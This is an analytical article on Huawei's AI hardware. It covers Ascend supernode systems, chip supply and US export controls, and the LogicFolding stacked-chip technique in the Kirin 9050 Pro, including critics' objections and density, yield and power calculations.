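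CloudMatrix also used 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's system, or about 2.5 times as much for each calculation. Some of the extra power goes to the connections between chips. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper, which only works over short distances. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced an optical system with 256 chips in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and colleagues thought using more power to get more performance made more sense in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

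Huawei has since planned much larger systems. Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, for the fourth quarter of 2026. He said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power.

His comparison also shows how weak the individual Ascend chips are. The "144" is the number of dies, and each Nvidia package contains two, so Huawei uses 114 times as many packages to get 6.7 times the computing power. One Nvidia package has as much computing power as 17 Ascends. McGuire arrived at the same ratio from the two companies' roadmaps.

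Linking 8,192 chips is also harder than linking 384. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate at full speed at once. In the SuperPoD, according to Epoch AI, data for a distant chip must pass through several layers of shared connections, which can become congested. The system could still do well on models that divide their work among many small "expert" networks, if the software keeps most traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth figures outsiders would need to check this.

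Patel and colleagues' praise for CloudMatrix is compatible with McGuire and Epoch AI's view that Huawei is falling behind. A customer who can get 384 Ascends and enough electricity can have a first-rate machine. But the weaker the chips, the more of them each system needs, so a limited supply fills fewer systems. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs. Patel and colleagues themselves argued in September 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would have effectively no competition in China once the foreign HBM ran out.

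### Late 2026

In September 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its term for these linked systems, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A year earlier it had shipped just over 300. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that the shipped supernodes were 910C systems and that 950 systems had only recently entered commercial use. Huawei did not say how many 950 systems it had shipped.

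Huawei also moved up the first version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. A new system with 4,096 of these chips would match the peak speed of the 8,192-chip SuperPoD. New optical parts would cut the new system's power use by more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

Huawei is struggling to meet demand for its Ascend chips even in China. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the shortage at the September event. Days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it had put off selling the chips abroad. Foreign customers can instead rent them through the Ascend 950 cloud service, which Huawei opened to them on 30 November, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas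 markets* (TechNode, 2026).

Chinese AI companies have found Ascends easier to use for running models than for training them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames immature software, and says Chinese labs are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. The 950 may help, because it supports the programming model behind Nvidia's software.

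Access to Nvidia's chips has changed often with American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce it. Washington also blocked sales of Nvidia's cut-down H20 to China, then decided to license them. That December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

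Chinese companies had been getting around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US export-control agency, BIS, tightened the rules again to stop this (BIS, 2026). Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also tightens the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for unapproved designers, which could make another deal like Sophgo's harder.

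Chinese companies get roughly 30% of their AI computing power from overseas data centres, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure exceeds the computing power of all the chips Huawei is likely to produce that year.

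Tencent said the restrictions could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Domestic chips can't quickly fill the gap. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

Smuggling may provide more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Those statistics include ordinary servers and legal shipments through other countries, but the high average price of servers arriving via Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many contain AI chips.

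Beijing is also keeping out about 600,000 Nvidia H200s by withholding approval for them to enter from Hong Kong, according to Kok and colleagues, who cite Reuters. Those chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. In December 2025, McGuire said China's refusal of American chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That is harder to believe after another year of shortages, though Beijing may still be holding out for better chips.

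## Can Huawei make up for older lithography by stacking chips?

Huawei has used stacking to make a faster and more efficient phone chip without better lithography. But stacking takes extra silicon, which Huawei's AI business is short of.

Huawei (2026) announced the method on 25 May 2026 in Shanghai, at ISCAS, a yearly academic conference on circuits. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented a new measure, Tau scaling, and a way of stacking circuits, LogicFolding. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. Fortune (2026) wrote that making 1.4nm chips in quantity would defy the industry's consensus that anything from 5nm down needs EUV machines. But Huawei plans to reach that density by putting one layer of transistors on top of another, without printing anything that fine.

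### Measuring delay instead of size

Smaller transistors switch faster, and packing them closely leaves signals less far to travel. He Tingbo (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, argued that this saved time was always the real benefit of shrinking. She wants the industry to track the delay itself, which she writes as the Greek letter τ (tau), everywhere from a single transistor to a whole data centre. Each generation divides the delay by a factor α:

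$$\tau_{n+1} = \frac{\tau_n}{\alpha}$$

From Huawei's experience, she puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. Because the rate differs for each kind of product, this is more a record of Huawei's progress than a predictive law.

LogicFolding applies the idea inside a chip. In each cycle of a processor's clock, signals must travel from one set of storage cells, through logic gates, to the next set. The slowest of these paths limits the clock speed, and much of its delay comes from long wires. Huawei splits such paths between two layers of silicon, so a signal travels a few micrometres vertically to the other layer instead of hundreds of micrometres sideways.

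The layers need a very large number of connections, which hybrid bonding provides. The factory lines up two wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them slowly. The oxide on the two surfaces fuses, and the copper pads set into it expand until they merge. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) describes the technique as necessary once connections are 10 micrometres apart or less. That is roughly the spacing in some of today's most advanced commercial logic chips, according to He Tingbo's follow-up paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). Huawei's connections are 1.5 micrometres apart.

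The pads have to be closely spaced because the top wires on each layer are only 0.72 micrometres apart. If the pads are much farther apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach them, which adds back some of the wire length that folding removed. He Tingbo recommends keeping the pad spacing below about 3 times the wire spacing, and Huawei's is 2.1 times.

Huawei bonds whole wafers and cuts them up afterwards. He Tingbo prefers this because wafer-handling equipment starts out far more accurate than machines that pick up and place single dies. Export controls may also have influenced the choice. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, as saying that the controls strictly limit die-placing machines, while wafer bonders from Austria's EVG Group are easier to get.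 Chinese toolmakers have also begun to supply bonding equipment.

### Cutress's objections

Cutress thought Tau scaling was a reasonable idea presented too grandly. Engineers have long used Moore's Law, which counts transistors, as a proxy for performance, so Zafar quoted him as saying that Huawei was "refocusing the view" rather than redefining it. The label has since become even looser. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, wrote that every phone in the series has a chip based on Tau scaling, but one of those chips, the Kirin 9030, doesn't use folding.

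He also objected that stacking was not new. He showed a 2021 slide in which AMD presented chip-on-chip designs, and recalled that the first hybrid-bonded product from TSMC and AMD had connections 9 micrometres apart. TSMC and Intel plan to reduce this spacing to about 4. A spacing of about 2 micrometres with logic on both layers was new to him, and he said it would lead the market "significantly". AMD's stacked processors, by comparison, put cache memory above or below the logic.

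Huawei now sells phones with the chip, so production has moved past the laboratory stage that worried Cutress. He Tingbo puts the bonding yield at about 100%, with spare connections replacing failed ones, but this isn't the yield of finished chips.

Cutress also said that hybrid bonding takes ten times as much energy per square centimetre as EUV does for leading-edge 2nm transistors, which makes production slower and good yields harder to reach. He said this while describing ASML bonding equipment he had seen at a show. Zafar's account gives no measurement to support the ratio and leaves unclear whether Cutress meant one EUV exposure or all the exposures a 2nm wafer needs, which would greatly change the comparison.

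His suspicion that AI wrote Huawei's paper, based on its stubby sentences and vocabulary, is a remark about style and leaves the engineering untouched.

### Does a second storey raise density?

Cutress explained his main objection with the example of a three-bedroom bungalow whose owner adds a second storey with three more bedrooms. A town planner, who counts bedrooms per plot of land, would say the density had doubled, while a builder, who counts them per square metre of floor, would say it hadn't changed. Cutress said the chip industry counts like the builder and Huawei was counting like the planner. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) used almost the same comparison to praise the chip, likening it to a single-storey flat upgraded to a duplex.

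Huawei claims 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the folded chip, against 155 million for the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. Neither figure is a count of actual transistors. He Tingbo calculates density from the dimensions of a standard cell:

$$\text{density} = \frac{2}{\text{gate pitch} \times \text{cell height}}$$

SemiAnalysis's laboratory measured 57 nm and 228 nm on N+3. With these dimensions, the formula gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's figure for the flat chip. The laboratory's own density for N+3 is lower, at 113 million, because it averages two common types of cell. Folding changes neither dimension, so the formula can give 238 million only if Huawei adds the two layers together and divides by the area of one.

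Spread over both layers, the density depends on how much of the footprint each one fills. Photographs by the chip analysts Kurnal Insights settle this. Both dies measure 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm², according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Each square millimetre of footprint therefore contains two of silicon:

$$\frac{238}{2} = 119 \text{ million per mm}^2 \text{ of silicon}$$

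That is 23% below the flat chip's 155 million. Part of the drop comes from the lower die, which SMIC apparently made on its older N+2 process. N+2 comes to 126 million by the same formula, so two full layers would average 140 million. He Tingbo's May paper doesn't explain the rest of the drop.

The relevant density for cost is transistors per area of silicon, counting every layer, because SMIC has to process a wafer for each one. The Kirin 9030 Pro has about 140 mm² of silicon and the folded chip has 241 mm², or 72% more. If Huawei's densities held across the whole of both chips, the folded chip would have only about 32% more transistors.

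Defects add to the cost because Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it can't join only the good dies. At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, the rate estimated earlier for N+2, about 62% of dies this size would be flawless, but only 38% of stacks would have two flawless dies. Spare memory cells could save some of the defective stacks.

The planner's measure is more useful for judging speed, since a smaller footprint means shorter wires. It also matters in phones, where space is tight.

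Huawei's long-term target also uses the planner's measure. The May paper forecasts more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, by 2031 in one passage and by 2035 in another. On SemiAnalysis's scale, the roadmap reaches 215 million in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded that such a jump would need a third layer, some EUV or much finer DUV printing. They also applied Huawei's method to the MI450X, an AMD AI chip that stacks a 2nm die on a 3nm one, and got 460 million for 2026. Huawei's 2031 target would match the density of an unstacked 1.4nm chip, but its competitors can also stack chips.

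### Do shorter wires help?

Huawei's case for folding doesn't depend on the density figure. A working chip uses most of its power charging and discharging its wires and transistors:

$$P = a\,C V^2 f$$

*C* is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuit needs for each volt, *V* is the voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and *a* is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle. He Tingbo argues that wires account for more of *C* than transistors do. Folding shortened the wires by about 20% on typical cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths. In one block, the number of clock buffers, the amplifiers that pass the clock signal along, fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

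The fairest test is the main CPU core, because extra copies of it can't speed up a task that has to run in sequence. At the same benchmark score as the flat chip, the folded core used 41% less power. Its clock was 9% slower and its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Those two changes explain almost all of the saving:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{1.1}\right)^2 \times 0.91 \approx 0.61$$

This leaves little direct saving from lower capacitance. Shorter wires probably helped indirectly. When signals travel shorter distances, the transistors can switch more slowly, at a lower voltage, and still finish in time.

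Huawei's headline power saving of 66% on the part of the chip that runs AI models is weaker evidence for folding. The flat chip had one large AI core and two small ones, while the folded chip has four large ones running at a 63% lower clock speed. Even on a flat chip, many slow cores can use less power than a few fast ones, so some of the saving comes from having more silicon rather than from folding.

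Heat is a harder problem, because the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper one. He Tingbo writes that the lower layer runs only a few degrees warmer and that the designers avoid placing one hot spot above another. But at matched performance, the signal processor's power fell by 25% while its footprint shrank by 40%, so it produced 24% more heat per square millimetre of footprint. She reports that next year's version has fixed this. At full speed, the folded graphics and AI blocks also run at a higher power density than the flat ones.

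Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, saw little new in the announcement and thought Huawei had simply rebranded advanced packaging. He wrote that such ideas have been around for five decades, but cost and heat have held them back. He couldn't judge China's chip-design software, but thought it might prove highly disruptive.

Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* is more favourable. Futurum is a research firm with many technology companies as clients, and it used AI to help write the piece. It found Tau scaling the most coherent proposal yet for advancing chips after Moore's Law. It agreed with Cutress that the fine spacing, if it holds up, would be ahead of anything TSMC or Intel has demonstrated in volume. But Huawei has to make folding work only in selected places on its own chip, while TSMC and Intel must make their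 methods work for dozens of customers.

Futurum also considered the design tools immature, and He Tingbo largely agrees. Ordinary software lays out one flat chip at a time. Software for full folding has to place cells across both layers at once and allow for slight differences between the two wafers. Every vertical connection also adds some delay, so a fold is worthwhile only where it saves more time than the connections add. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for this kind of design.

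### The first folded chip

Huawei launched the folded chip on 7 September 2026 as the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone that folds in three. Huawei claimed that the phone's overall performance was 42% better than the previous model's, with gains of 24% on a single core and 52% on multiple cores, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). The previous model used a Kirin 9020, made on N+2, so some of that gain comes from the move to N+3. He Tingbo reports that the folded chip performs 18% better than the flat N+3 chip on Huawei's own CPU benchmark at full speed. The main core's clock rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, after gaining only 0.15 GHz over the previous three generations.

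The Mate 90 series followed on 1 October. Of its three main models, only the most expensive, the 9,499-yuan Pro Max, has the folded chip. One commentator quoted by 凤凰网 took this as a sign that the yield of finished stacks may still be low, though phone makers often reserve their best chip for the top model. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

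Geekerwan, a video channel that tests hardware, had a laboratory slice the chip open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die does the computing and appears to be made on N+3. The lower die holds the cache, the input and output circuits and the clock generators, and appears to be made on N+2. About 80,000 copper-filled holes carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of that die's usable area.

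This is less radical than the logic-on-logic stacking that impressed Cutress. In the main CPU core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, with their caches directly below. Huawei splits individual blocks between the layers much more finely than AMD does, and even the small caches closest to the core are on the lower die, but most of that die isn't logic. He Tingbo had called the design "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected paths.

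Analysts at Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and thought it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. They still saw yield and heat as problems for mass production. According to All About Industries, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw LogicFolding as progress for Huawei but not yet a threat to TSMC.

### Folding the Ascend

Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its AI chips around 2030, with the Ascend 990. Until then it will rely on more established ways of joining dies, including coarser hybrid bonding.

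He Tingbo expects AI chips to need stacking because computing capacity grows with a die's area, while data and power come in along its edge. Doubling the side of a square die makes room for four times as many computing circuits but only doubles the edge. Bringing memory and power in through the top and bottom faces would let both grow as fast as computing capacity.

The phone chip is only limited evidence that this will work, because it draws a few watts while an Ascend draws hundreds. Stacking would also reduce yield more for an Ascend. At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, only 4% of stacked pairs of Ascend 950 dies would be flawless, compared with about 20% of single dies. Even if Huawei sold many of the flawed pairs with faulty cores switched off, each folded chip would still use two dies' worth of SMIC's scarce wafers. Unless supply improves a great deal by 2030, Huawei may have to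 choose between making better Ascends and making more of them.
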